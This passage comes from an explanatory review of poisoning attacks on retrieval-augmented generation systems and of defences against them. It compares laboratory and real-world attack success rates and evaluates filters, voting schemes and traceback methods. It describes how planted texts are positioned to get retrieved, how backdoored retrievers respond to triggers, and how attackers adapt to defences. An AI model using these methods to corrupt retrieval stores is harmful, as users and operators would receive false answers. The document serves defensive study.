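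If a few named people maintain a store, such as a hospital's approved drug guidelines, and somebody reads the extracted text of every addition, an attacker would need a dishonest maintainer or a stolen account to get text into it. The same is true of an agent that keeps each user's memory separate and saves nothing from outside content.

The cases outside the laboratory all involve public web pages, so they leave open whether attackers often poison internal files and memories. ConfusedPilot, MINJA and Forcepoint's travel assistant show that people with ordinary access can do this, but all three are demonstrations by researchers.

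Researchers have studied how to exploit these entry points much more than how to guard them. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 are mainly about poisoning the store before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers are mainly about protecting the store at that stage, for example by checking a document's source before admitting it.

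## Whether laboratory attack rates carry over to working systems

An attacker who gets text into a retrieval store still has to make the system change its answer. Researchers usually measure how often this happens on systems they build for testing, where the best-known attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeds more than 90% of the time. Systems in daily use differ from these in ways that can greatly lower the rate.

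### What the standard test assumes

The main experiments by Zou and colleagues set the pattern for much of the later work.

| Feature | In the PoisonedRAG test | In a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The attacker knows the exact wording | Users choose their own words |
| Answers | One short fact | May be explanations, comparisons or advice |
| Search | One dense retriever | May combine vectors with keywords |
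| Reranking | None | May reorder the results with a cross-encoder |
| Texts given to the generator | Five | May be more, from several searches |
| Generator | Models first released by 2023 | May be newer, and may reason before answering |
| Success | The false answer appears anywhere in the output | Harm depends on what the reader takes from the whole answer |

The attack success rate can also overstate the damage, because even without poison the system answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly, depending on the dataset. On Natural Questions, it answered 70 of the 100 correctly before the attack. The black-box attack produced the false answer for 97 of the 100, so it spoiled between 67 and 70 of those 70 correct answers. Accuracy therefore fell by about 70 percentage points, although the attack success rate was 97%.

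Zou and colleagues checked their automatic scoring by hand for five generators, and the manual rates ranged from three percentage points above the automatic ones to eight below. This supports the automatic method for that experiment, in which planted texts filled nearly the whole context. It is weaker evidence for using the method on systems that also retrieve genuine texts, because their answers are more likely to mention both the planted and the genuine version.

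### Testing the whole pipeline

In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) counted those mixed answers separately. They built a question-answering program with LangChain and varied ten of its settings, including chunk size, retriever, reranker and generator. The default generator was Llama 3 8B, which received six chunks. The store held a genuine document for each of 119 questions, plus 3,000 unrelated documents. They reworded the questions, partly because the generators had probably seen the originals in training.

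The attacker planted one document per question. The table shows the results with the default settings.

| Planted document | Correct answer | False answer | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% |
| False document, unoptimised | 42.9% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| With the question at the start of the document | 42.9% | 23.5% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| With the question just before the false claim | 38.7% | 38.7% | 19.3% | 3.4% |

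Black-box PoisonedRAG also gets its texts retrieved by copying the question into them. Those texts are short, but software splits longer documents into chunks and may separate the question from the false claim. Putting the question next to the claim largely avoids this. Three more elaborate methods of raising a document's rank did no better. They produced false answers to between 18.5% and 37.0% of questions when the optimised text was next to the claim or in a position the method chose.

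The scoring used by Zou and colleagues would count the mixed answers as successes, raising the rate in the last row from 38.7% to 58%. Whether that is fair depends on the attacker's aim. A resident who reads that the library closes at either noon or five o'clock may check before going, but a mixed answer may be all a company needs to cast doubt on a rival's solvency.

No setting stopped the attacks without harming the system. De Stefano and colleagues combined the most promising settings, including GPT-4 as the generator, a larger embedding model and 12 chunks instead of six. When the attack put a copy of the question in its most effective position, false answers fell only from 38.7% to 31.9%, while answers that gave both the true and false versions fell from 19.3% to 4.2%. A document that a language model had rewritten to rank well still produced false answers to 42.9% of questions.

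In a smaller test with 20 questions, increasing the number of genuine documents from one to four lowered the success rate of six planted documents from about 60% to about 45%.

### Adding genuine evidence

Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested this protection on a larger scale in the benchmark that also re-tested the trigger attacks. They ran 13 attacks on five sets of questions, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as both generator and judge. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG's texts still filled 96% of the context, but the attack produced the false answer only 62% of the time.

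The lower rate does not show that newer generators resist poisoning, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted passages and often failed to produce one that worked. The success rate rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the passages, and it was also 84% when GPT-4.1 generated the answers.

Even the ranking of the attacks changed. Planted commands had succeeded less often than PoisonedRAG's false claims with PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, but with GPT-4o-mini they succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 62% for PoisonedRAG. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a single planted text on four GPT models and found that commands succeeded 67% to 85% of the time, more often than PoisonedRAG with every model.

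Zhang, Xin and colleagues then added 5 or 30 texts per target question that supported the correct answer. The table shows the success rates of black-box PoisonedRAG and of CorruptRAG's second version, which uses ordinary prose to present the correct answer as outdated.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG: original store | 5 texts added | 30 texts added | CorruptRAG: original store | 5 texts added | 30 texts added |
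|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 65% | 35% | 11% | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 96% | 65% | 33% |

The larger expansion added only 3,000 texts to the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions store, so the effect came from the texts' relevance. In the original store, the retriever found just one text supporting the correct answer for most target questions.

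But the added texts were unusually strong competitors. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the correct answer, and each began with the target question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. On Natural Questions, the planted share of the context fell from 96% to 48% with five added texts and to 19% with thirty. Ordinary documents rarely repeat a user's question word for word, so the same number of them would probably displace fewer planted texts.

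Phantom had succeeded in its original tests but failed completely in the re-test, which the benchmark paper attributes to ranking texts by cosine similarity. When the researchers switched to the dot product, Phantom made the system refuse 97% of triggered questions on each of three datasets, and BadRAG's rate rose to between 72% and 81%. A longer vector can raise a text's dot product but not its cosine similarity. An operator might choose between the two measures without considering security.

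### Longer answers and specialist subjects

The criticism so far is that laboratory tests make attacks look too strong, but Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeRAG* that many tests use attacks too crude to be informative, because simple filters remove irrelevant text and models can correct false claims about facts they already know. They collected Chinese news from August and September 2024, whose details a model is less likely to know from training, and wrote 100 questions that ask what, why or how, each with eight genuine passages.

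They wrote four kinds of hostile text for these questions:

- passages that repeat one part of the answer and crowd out the rest;
- genuine passages that people edited slightly so that they contradict the others;
- passages with an advertisement worked into them;
- false safety warnings that tell the model to distrust the other evidence and refuse.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 retrievers, filters and generators, and report that all four kinds of attack made the service worse. Even the most obvious kind easily got past existing components. However, in some tests they inserted texts after the retrieval and filtering steps. Those tests show how the later components respond but don't measure how often an attacker's text would reach them.

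They measure retrieval with a score that rewards finding genuine passages and leaving out hostile ones:

RA = (share of genuine passages retrieved + 1 − share of hostile passages retrieved) / 2

A system that retrieves everything and one that retrieves nothing both score 0.5, so the two shares are more informative than the combined score.

Specialist collections could be harder to poison, since their texts are technical and some retrievers are trained for them. Xian, Zhang and colleagues tested this with medical texts in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024). They tested all 225 combinations of three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five types of planted information. The largest collection was a sample of about two million abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and one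 retriever, MedCPT, was built for biomedical text.

The attacker appended the planted information to a copy of the question, and the attack succeeded if the resulting text ranked in the top two. When MedCPT searched a collection of textbooks using questions from medical examinations, planted personal information succeeded 78% of the time. Success rates were also high across the other combinations of collection, retriever and question set, and a test on legal questions gave similar results. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the rate was still about 80% in most cases.

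Xian and colleagues attribute this to the direction in which the added text moves the question's vector. If the two texts have nearly perpendicular vectors, the question's vector moves roughly at a right angle to itself, so its dot product with the original question hardly changes. In the town's store, the library question has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the added text moves it by (−0.3, 0.4), to (0.5, 1.0). The dot product with the question is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.00, which is higher than text A's 0.96. The cosine is 0.89, so text A would stay first under that measure. Medical questions were easy targets partly because the genuine documents were often not very similar to them.

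These rates cover only retrieval. Some of the planted information was unrelated to the question, and a generator could ignore it, as happened with most of the passages made by Zhong and colleagues. The study therefore shows that a specialist retriever offers little protection, but not how often a doctor would receive a false answer.

### Mixed search, reranking, reasoning and repeated search

Mixed search adds a keyword score to the vector score, usually with a weight for each. This should weaken attacks that rely on strange strings of tokens, since they had no effect on BM25, a keyword method. It should help much less against PoisonedRAG, whose texts contain the whole question and so match its keywords as well as its meaning. De Stefano and colleagues tested several retrievers, including BM25 and a mixed retriever. In their tests, dense retrievers generally did better than keyword search,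 and a large embedding model gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance.

A reranker might demote a planted text that is close to the question in vector space but does not answer it. A PoisonedRAG text does state a direct answer, so a cross-encoder may still score it as relevant. The success of VerTox against neural ranking models also suggests that reranking is a weak defence. Two of the three rerankers that De Stefano and colleagues tried made little difference to the attacks. The third reduced them but also cut the system's accuracy without poison by about half.

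A model that reasons before answering can compare sources and notice that only one of them gives a particular date. But it can also reach the wrong answer if a planted text gives it a reason to think the genuine sources are out of date. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten generators, including the reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, and found all ten substantially vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular false answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence of how widely models differ than of how well those in use in 2026 resist attack.

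An agent that searches repeatedly has more chances to find the poison. If each search has a probability p of returning a planted text, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of m searches does so is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each search independently has a 20% chance of retrieving a poisoned text, an agent that searches five times has a 67% chance of retrieving at least one. But more searches also give the agent more chances to find genuine evidence, and the agent writes its own queries, which may not match a poisoned text written for the user's question. When Zou and colleagues tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, repeated search helped the defender more than the attacker. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO, compared with more than 90% on all three in the basic system.

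Other systems check whether retrieved text is useful. Self-RAG trains a language model to decide when to use retrieved text and to assess its own answers, while CRAG uses a separate model to grade the texts. PoisonedRAG succeeded 73% to 87% of the time against Self-RAG and 74% to 78% against CRAG. Both systems check mainly for relevance, and planted texts are relevant. FLARE, which searches only when the generator is unsure of its answer, was much more resistant in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, but this protection applies only to facts the generator already knows.

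The attacks in that benchmark were also weaker in conversations. The system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, and the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely.

### How far to discount the published rates

A sceptic could argue that attack success rates above 90% were measured on a kind of system that hardly anyone runs. In the standard test, the attacker knows the question, planted texts fill the context, and there is usually little evidence against them. Success falls to about 40% with one planted document in an ordinary pipeline, and to 3% when 30 strong texts support the correct answer. The sceptic would conclude that the published rates are close to an upper limit, and that a document store that covers its subject well already has much of the protection it needs.

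However, most of these attacks had not been adapted to the harder conditions. CorruptRAG, designed to overcome contrary evidence, still succeeded on 12% to 44% of questions against the 30 added texts. Attackers also choose their targets, so they can avoid well-covered questions. In the tests on live chatbots, planted text worked far better for invented people than for real species, which is consistent with this advantage.

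The evidence supports expecting much lower attack rates in working systems than in the laboratory for questions that many independent documents answer. The drop should be much smaller for questions that depend on a single page, such as a firm's internal rule or a notice about opening hours.

Most tests also assume a single attacker. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead prepares eight plausible false answers for each question, so that several attackers can compete. If three taxi firms all poisoned the town's store, each might have a low success rate even though residents rarely received an honest recommendation.

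Xu and colleagues call for more realistic targets and standardised evaluation. A test that could settle the disagreement would use a working system's document store and questions from its real users, and would record how many independent documents support each correct answer. The attackers would adapt their texts to the system's search, reranker and generator, and the researchers would report false and mixed answers separately. If adapted attacks failed whenever three or four ordinary documents supported the correct answer, the sceptic would be right about well-covered subjects, and the practical risk would depend on how many of the users' questions have only one good source. If the attacks kept succeeding, the protection seen in the benchmark would have come from its artificial texts or from unadapted attacks.

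## Filtering, tolerating and removing poison

An operator can refuse a suspicious document, keep it out of the search results, limit its influence on the generator, or trace and delete it after it has done harm. Researchers have given these options unequal attention. Xu and colleagues found 42 attacks that begin before retrieval but only four defence papers for that stage. Two of those four control what enters the store, and the other two trace texts that have already caused a wrong answer. Of the remaining defence papers, 12 protect the search, 21 act after retrieval, and 19 control who can read or infer private content.

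### Controls before indexing

A list of approved sources limits where the software may collect text. Write permissions determine who can add or change documents, and a provenance record shows where each document came from, who supplied it and when.

In the town's case, a source list would stop P if a stranger had put it on an unlisted website. Write permissions would stop it if only library staff could edit the library's pages. Both defences check where a text comes from, not whether it is true, so they would miss poison that arrives through a stolen staff account, an indexed complaint or a small edit to an approved article, as in the TKPA attack.

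A provenance record makes later repair easier, though it blocks nothing by itself. If the town finds P and knows who supplied it, staff can check everything else from the same supplier. Xu and colleagues list two systems of this type: D-RAG, which spreads provenance records and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which adds cryptographic proof of the path from evidence to answer. Such a proof could show that "noon" came from P, but not that P is true.

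The record also has to survive processing, which it did not when LightRAG merged several documents into one description.

### Why fluent poison passes filters

Many filters look for text that seems abnormal, poorly supported or separate from the rest. Xu and colleagues point out that newer attacks produce fluent text that fits in with the stored documents and ranks well, so these filters have little to detect. Perplexity is a clear example. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of documents before and after an attacker altered them.

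| Document | Natural Questions | FiQA (financial questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 143 | 143 |
| With tokens optimised for Contriever | 989 | 274 |
| With tokens optimised for multilingual E5 | 113 | 86 |
| With the target question added | 119 | 100 |
| Rewritten by a language model to match the question | 74 | 53 |

A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would catch the tokens optimised for Contriever. It could not catch the rewritten documents without also rejecting the unaltered ones, which have higher perplexity. Optimised tokens did not always have high perplexity either, as the row for multilingual E5 shows.

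*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity filtering on black-box PoisonedRAG texts for three sets of questions. A threshold above the perplexity of all 1,000 genuine texts in a sample missed every planted text. A lower threshold, which a tenth of the genuine texts exceeded, still missed all the planted texts on Natural Questions, 46% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

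Xu and colleagues recommend that defences rely instead on where a text came from, how it behaves across many questions, or how much it influences the answer.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that change how the system scores documents. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments, gives each fragment a vector, and averages the vectors in every possible group of a fixed size. Five fragments in groups of three give each document ten averaged vectors. The system builds ten indexes from these vectors, searches each one, and passes on the documents that appear most often in the ten lists.

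This works because fragments of a genuine document tend to have similar vectors. Some retrievers, including Contriever, learn to match random extracts from the same document. A string that an attacker has added to get a document retrieved may appear in only one or two fragments, so averaging the fragments' vectors dilutes its effect.

Suppose the string affects two of the five fragments. Of the ten groups, one contains neither affected fragment, six contain one and three contain both. If the system joined the fragments' text before encoding it, nine groups would contain some of the string, and any of them might rank highly. If averaging cancels the effect of one affected fragment, only the three groups containing both might still rank highly, and the document loses the majority vote. With three affected fragments, seven groups contain at least two, so the attacker wins the vote.

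Pathmanathan and colleagues assume this cancelling effect in their calculation. The vote also gives a strict guarantee only if the system passes a single document to the language model, because a planted document can get into a longer list without being the top result.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than the generator needs, then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and scores the document again. If hiding a stretch lowers the score by more than a set amount, the system removes those words. It then ranks the cleaned documents and keeps the best. An irrelevant document that ranked highly because of a few inserted words should now rank lower. The defence against BadRAG hid words in the question rather than in the documents.

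The tests used four retrievers and four attacks on 512 questions from each of two datasets. The attacker started with irrelevant documents and tried to get them retrieved, as a seller might try to place a product in unrelated searches. Both defences reduced the share of questions on which the attack succeeded, RAGPart by slightly more than RAGMask. Both also retrieved genuine documents less often than the unprotected retriever did, though the drop was smaller with RAGMask. In a smaller test, increasing the attacker's optimisation steps from 30 to 70 raised the success rate against multilingual E5 from 16% to 82%, but the rate stayed at zero with RAGPart.

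RAGMask needs more computation at query time because the retriever has to encode each masked version. RAGPart encodes the fragments in advance but searches ten times as many vectors in the five-fragment example. An attacker who knows about RAGPart could try to give one fragment a vector so long that it dominates the average. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that such vectors are hard to produce and easy to spot.

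P would get through both defences. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a plain false statement on the right subject can get through, such as a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. Such a text contains no wording added only to raise its score. It matches the question for the same reason a true statement does, and the retriever has no information about which is correct. The researchers conclude that the generator has to deal with this kind of poison.

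### TRIS

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place three filters, which they call layers, between the retriever and the generator:

- **Layer 1** encodes the retrieved texts again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- **Layer 2** compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each text and discards the text if they overlap too much.
- **Layer 3** asks a language model the question without any documents, then discards texts that strongly contradict its answer, unless they give evidence of a legitimate update.

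They tested it with Contriever, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 retrieved texts and five planted texts per question. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG still produced the false answer on Natural Questions with different combinations of layers.

| Layers | Black-box attack | White-box attack | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | – |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 0.013 s |
| 2 | 4% | about 71% | 0.008 s |
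| 3 | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 0.012 s |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

Layer 2 provides nearly all the protection against the black-box attack, and it works because that attack puts the question at the start of each planted text. When Bin Munir and colleagues used Contriever for Layer 1 too, the success rates did not differ significantly, so the benefit of that layer does not come from using a second model, although the design assumed it would. Adding Layer 3 to the other two made the black-box result worse, apparently because it also removed good passages.

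They then tested an attacker who knows the design of TRIS but not its settings, and who rewords the question at the start of each planted text. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50, and Layer 2 removed almost none of them. The attack succeeded 32% of the time with Layers 1 and 2, compared with 45% without a defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 44% of the time with both layers and 77% without a defence.

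In the same test, Layer 1 removed on average 17 texts per question from the Natural Questions results but left 2.5 of the five planted texts, so it discarded about half of the planted texts and a third of the genuine ones. Layer 3 then reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, taking 16 to 19 seconds per question.

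Layer 3 can help only if the model's training covered the subject to some extent. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it made no judgement and kept every document. Keeping documents it cannot judge is sensible, but it means the layer would leave P alone, since no model learned the town's library hours in training. TRIS also needs a long list of texts. With only five retrieved, the clusters were unreliable and the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know which model Layer 1 uses or where the thresholds lie.

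### RobustRAG and its guarantee

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to tolerate some poison reaching the generator. The generator answers from each passage separately, so a planted passage cannot affect the answers drawn from the others. The system then extracts keywords from these answers, keeps those that enough answers share, and uses them to write the final answer.

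Suppose the town's assistant retrieves ten passages about Saturday hours, two of them planted. Five of the genuine passages give the closing time, and the other three genuine ones do not mention it. The generator produces one answer per passage, so five answers contain "5 pm", two contain "noon" and three contain no time. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers, only "5 pm" remains.

The attacker can rewrite the two planted passages in any way, including adding signs of authority or commands, and "noon" will still have only two votes. Let c be the number of genuine passages that yield the correct keyword, f the number that yield the false one, p the number of planted passages and t the threshold. In this simplified version, the correct keyword stays and the false one goes whenever

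c ≥ t > p + f

In the example, 5 ≥ 3 > 2 + 0. The table shows what happens if the conditions change while the threshold stays at three.

| Ten passages | Votes for "5 pm" | Votes for "noon" | Keywords kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted, five genuine with the answer | 5 | 2 | 5 pm |
| The same, but another genuine passage is an old notice that says noon | 5 | 3 | Both |
| Four planted, three genuine with the answer | 3 | 4 | Both |
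| Two planted, two genuine with the answer | 2 | 2 | Neither |

If both keywords remain, the attacker may win. If neither does, the system may give no answer, which would suit an attacker trying to prevent one. A different threshold would fix the problem in the second row, but not in the last two. With five planted texts among ten passages, no threshold works, because the correct keyword would need at least six votes and only five genuine passages remain.

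The guarantee is therefore strongest for questions that many passages answer independently. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, most target questions from Natural Questions started with only one such passage. A threshold low enough to keep that passage's vote would also admit a single planted text.

Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG has a certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions from the RQA dataset and 31% to 38% on its open questions. Certified accuracy counts only questions whose answers provably stay correct whatever the planted passages contain, as long as the number of planted passages stays within the assumed limit. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method. Xu and colleagues note that few other defence papers report tests against such attackers. RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and over time, is one that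 does.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG impractically assumes that each relevant document answers the question by itself, that the retriever finds enough of these documents, and that the operator can run the language model separately on each one. The first assumption fails for many HotpotQA questions, where no single passage contains the whole answer.

### TrustRAG and sparse attention

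TrustRAG (2025) combines filtering with an optional check against the generator's own knowledge. This check resembles Layer 3 of TRIS. Xu and colleagues say TrustRAG uses clusters to identify weakly supported texts, while Bin Munir and colleagues say it ranks texts by a trust score.

Bin Munir and colleagues tested both older defences against the black-box attack on 100 questions from each dataset. They left out TrustRAG's optional check and simplified RobustRAG's keyword extraction, so the results may understate how well either defence works. Each cell gives the share of false answers, then the share of correct ones.

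| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |

Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 76%, 74% and 82% of the questions correctly. Under attack with TRIS, its accuracy was 2, 16 and 6 percentage points lower. These gaps combine the effect of the remaining poison with that of losing genuine texts, so they do not show how much accuracy an operator would lose by using TRIS when there is no attack.

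RobustRAG's 5% accuracy on HotpotQA is doubtful. When Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the test in the same setting with 30 questions, they measured 53% and could not explain the difference. With a better threshold, RobustRAG reached 67% accuracy and let through false answers 3% of the time. It needed 31 to 36 language model calls per question.

They also turned on TrustRAG's optional check and tested it against reworded planted texts. TrustRAG gave the false answer to 6 of 30 questions (20%) and TRIS to 8 (27%). When the attacker also varied the wording of the false claims, the rates rose to 30% and 33%. These defences clearly do worse once the attacker adapts, but the test is too small to rank them.

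SDAG, from 2026, uses sparse attention to isolate documents from each other without answering from each one separately. Attention lets a language model use one part of its input when processing another. Normally the model can use an earlier document when it processes a later one, so planted text can change how it represents genuine text. SDAG blocks attention between documents, but the model can still use all the documents when it writes the answer.

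In the town's example, P could no longer influence how the model processes text A. The model would still have both closing times to choose from, with no vote count to decide between them. An operator who uses a commercial model through an online service also could not change how its attention works.

### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

Traceback starts after an attack has succeeded. RAGForensics, by Zhang and colleagues, starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the top k texts with the attacked RAG system's own retriever and uses a language model to judge whether each text encourages the reported answer. It removes the texts that do, searches again, and repeats this until it has k texts that do not.

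Suppose a resident reports that the website gave noon as the closing time. The town's retriever returns A and P. The language model marks P as responsible, so RAGForensics removes it and searches again. The retriever now returns A and B, neither of which supports "noon", so the process ends without examining the rest of the store.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each of three datasets, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the texts. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly in every case. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and marked at most 2.7% of the genuine ones as planted. The results changed little as the number of planted texts per question rose from 5 to 40.

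They also tested two ways an informed attacker might deceive the language model. One was to add a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer, and the other was to include the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the planted texts. This is encouraging for attacks such as CorruptRAG, whose texts also mention the correct answer, but the researchers did not test it.

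RAGForensics tests whether poison caused a wrong answer by removing the marked texts and asking the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it, and they propose adding a correct text to the store instead.

RAGForensics depends on honest and accurate reports, because the language model judges whether a text supports the reported answer, not whether the text is true. If somebody reported "5 pm" as an error, RAGForensics could mark texts A and B for deletion. The town would need to check the report before removing anything, or an attacker could use the feedback button to delete genuine documents. RAGForensics also cannot trace attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one, because the reported answer may have no clear connection to the planted texts.

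### Looking for influence before the answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for a likely false answer before the generator writes anything. Their system, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a retrieved text affects the probability that the generator will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". If y is that opening and x₁ to xₙ are the vectors of the tokens in the text, the influence of token i is

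‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

This is the size of the gradient, so a high value means a small change in the token's vector would greatly change the probability. TRACE ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same phrase ranks among the most influential in several texts, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of the fixed opening. It raises an alert if the same tokens are again influential in several texts.

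In PoisonedRAG attacks, which use five texts, the repeated phrase is often the attacker's answer. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms for 13% of clean questions, averaged over three small open models and three datasets. It identified at least part of the attacker's answer in 81% of attacks.

TRACE is also faster than RAGForensics. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question and detected 99% of attacks, while RAGForensics took 9.0 seconds and detected 96%. But the comparison used TRACE's most sensitive setting and did not include false alarms. TRACE also needs the generator's weights to calculate gradients, whereas RAGForensics only needs to query a model.

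False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 retrieves poison, and users ask 100,000 questions. At the balanced setting, TRACE would flag about 88 of the 100 poisoned cases but also about 13,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screening before a more careful check.

Genuine texts can also agree with each other. In 17 sets with at least three genuine passages supporting the correct answer, TRACE raised a false alarm 39% of the time. This is a problem for anyone combining TRACE with RobustRAG, because RobustRAG relies on the agreement that TRACE treats as a sign of attack. TRACE also does not cover attacks with a single planted text, since there is no repetition to detect.

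### Checking the retriever itself

Most of these defences rely on the retriever. RAGMask uses it to score masked documents, and RAGForensics uses it to find suspect texts. If the retriever has a backdoor, either defence may produce misleading results. For instance, if a resident's library question contained "kindly", the town's tampered encoder would return irrelevant texts. RAGForensics might then find nothing to delete, because those texts would not support a wrong closing time.

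The simplest check is to compare the retriever's file with a signed copy from the original publisher. A mismatch would reveal an edited and republished model, but a match does not rule out a backdoor inserted before the file was signed.

An operator can also send the same questions to a second retriever from an unrelated source. In the town's store, both retrievers should return A and B for the ordinary library question. When the question contains "kindly", the clean one should still return A and B, while the tampered one returns D and C. Without a second retriever, the operator might find the same sudden change by removing one word at a time from a question.

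Neither comparison is conclusive, because good retrievers often rank texts differently and the operator does not know which trigger to try. Ordinary accuracy tests are even less reliable, since the backdoored retrievers in *Backdoor in the Loop* performed almost normally without the trigger. Further processing could also make these retrievers look cleaner to detectors. An operator with serious doubts should probably replace the retriever rather than try to prove that it is safe.

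A second encoder inside a filter, such as Layer 1 of TRIS, offers only partial protection. It examines only the texts that the first retriever returned, so it cannot recover genuine evidence that a backdoor has kept out of the results.

### What repair involves

To remove P, the town can delete the text and its vector, or rebuild the index without it. The other vectors do not change, and nobody has to retrain a model.

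A backdoor in a model's weights cannot be deleted on its own. The operator can install a clean retriever but then has to re-encode the whole store, because vectors from different retrievers are not comparable. Further training is less certain to work. CAREAttack kept most of its effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and the training that weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo targeted that exact behaviour. If the poison entered a commercial generator's training data, the operator may have to wait for the supplier to repair the model or switch to another one.

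| Poisoned part | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the store | Delete it and its vector | Copies, and the route by which it entered |
| Knowledge graph | Delete the source text and rebuild the affected relations and summaries | Claims in merged descriptions without a source label |
| Agent's memory | Delete the false record and any records based on it | Later records that imitate its reasoning |
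| Retriever | Install a clean one and encode the store again | Planted texts that rank well without the backdoor |
| Generator | Retrain or replace it | Behaviour that the repair training did not target |

Planted text is easier to remove than a backdoor but may not be easier to find, because P may be one text among millions, while the operator knows which file holds the retriever's weights. Even after the operator removes P, the attacker can add it again through the same account or form. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that traceback should identify the compromised source as well as the text.

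Deletion can also fail for technical reasons. Tran and colleagues cite work in which Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. A cached copy can preserve a false statement in the same way.

Other copies come from normal use, in employees' reports, agents' memories and reworded summaries. Searching for the original sentence will not find all of these. If the system logs the texts used for each answer, the operator can at least see which answers used P and trace them to later documents and memories.

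The log can also identify people who acted on the answer. A resident who stayed at home on Saturday afternoon has lost little, but a clerk may have printed new signs, and someone in a hospital or bank may have given a dose or approved a loan. Deleting the poisoned text doesn't undo those decisions, so the operator has to contact the people involved and correct each decision individually.
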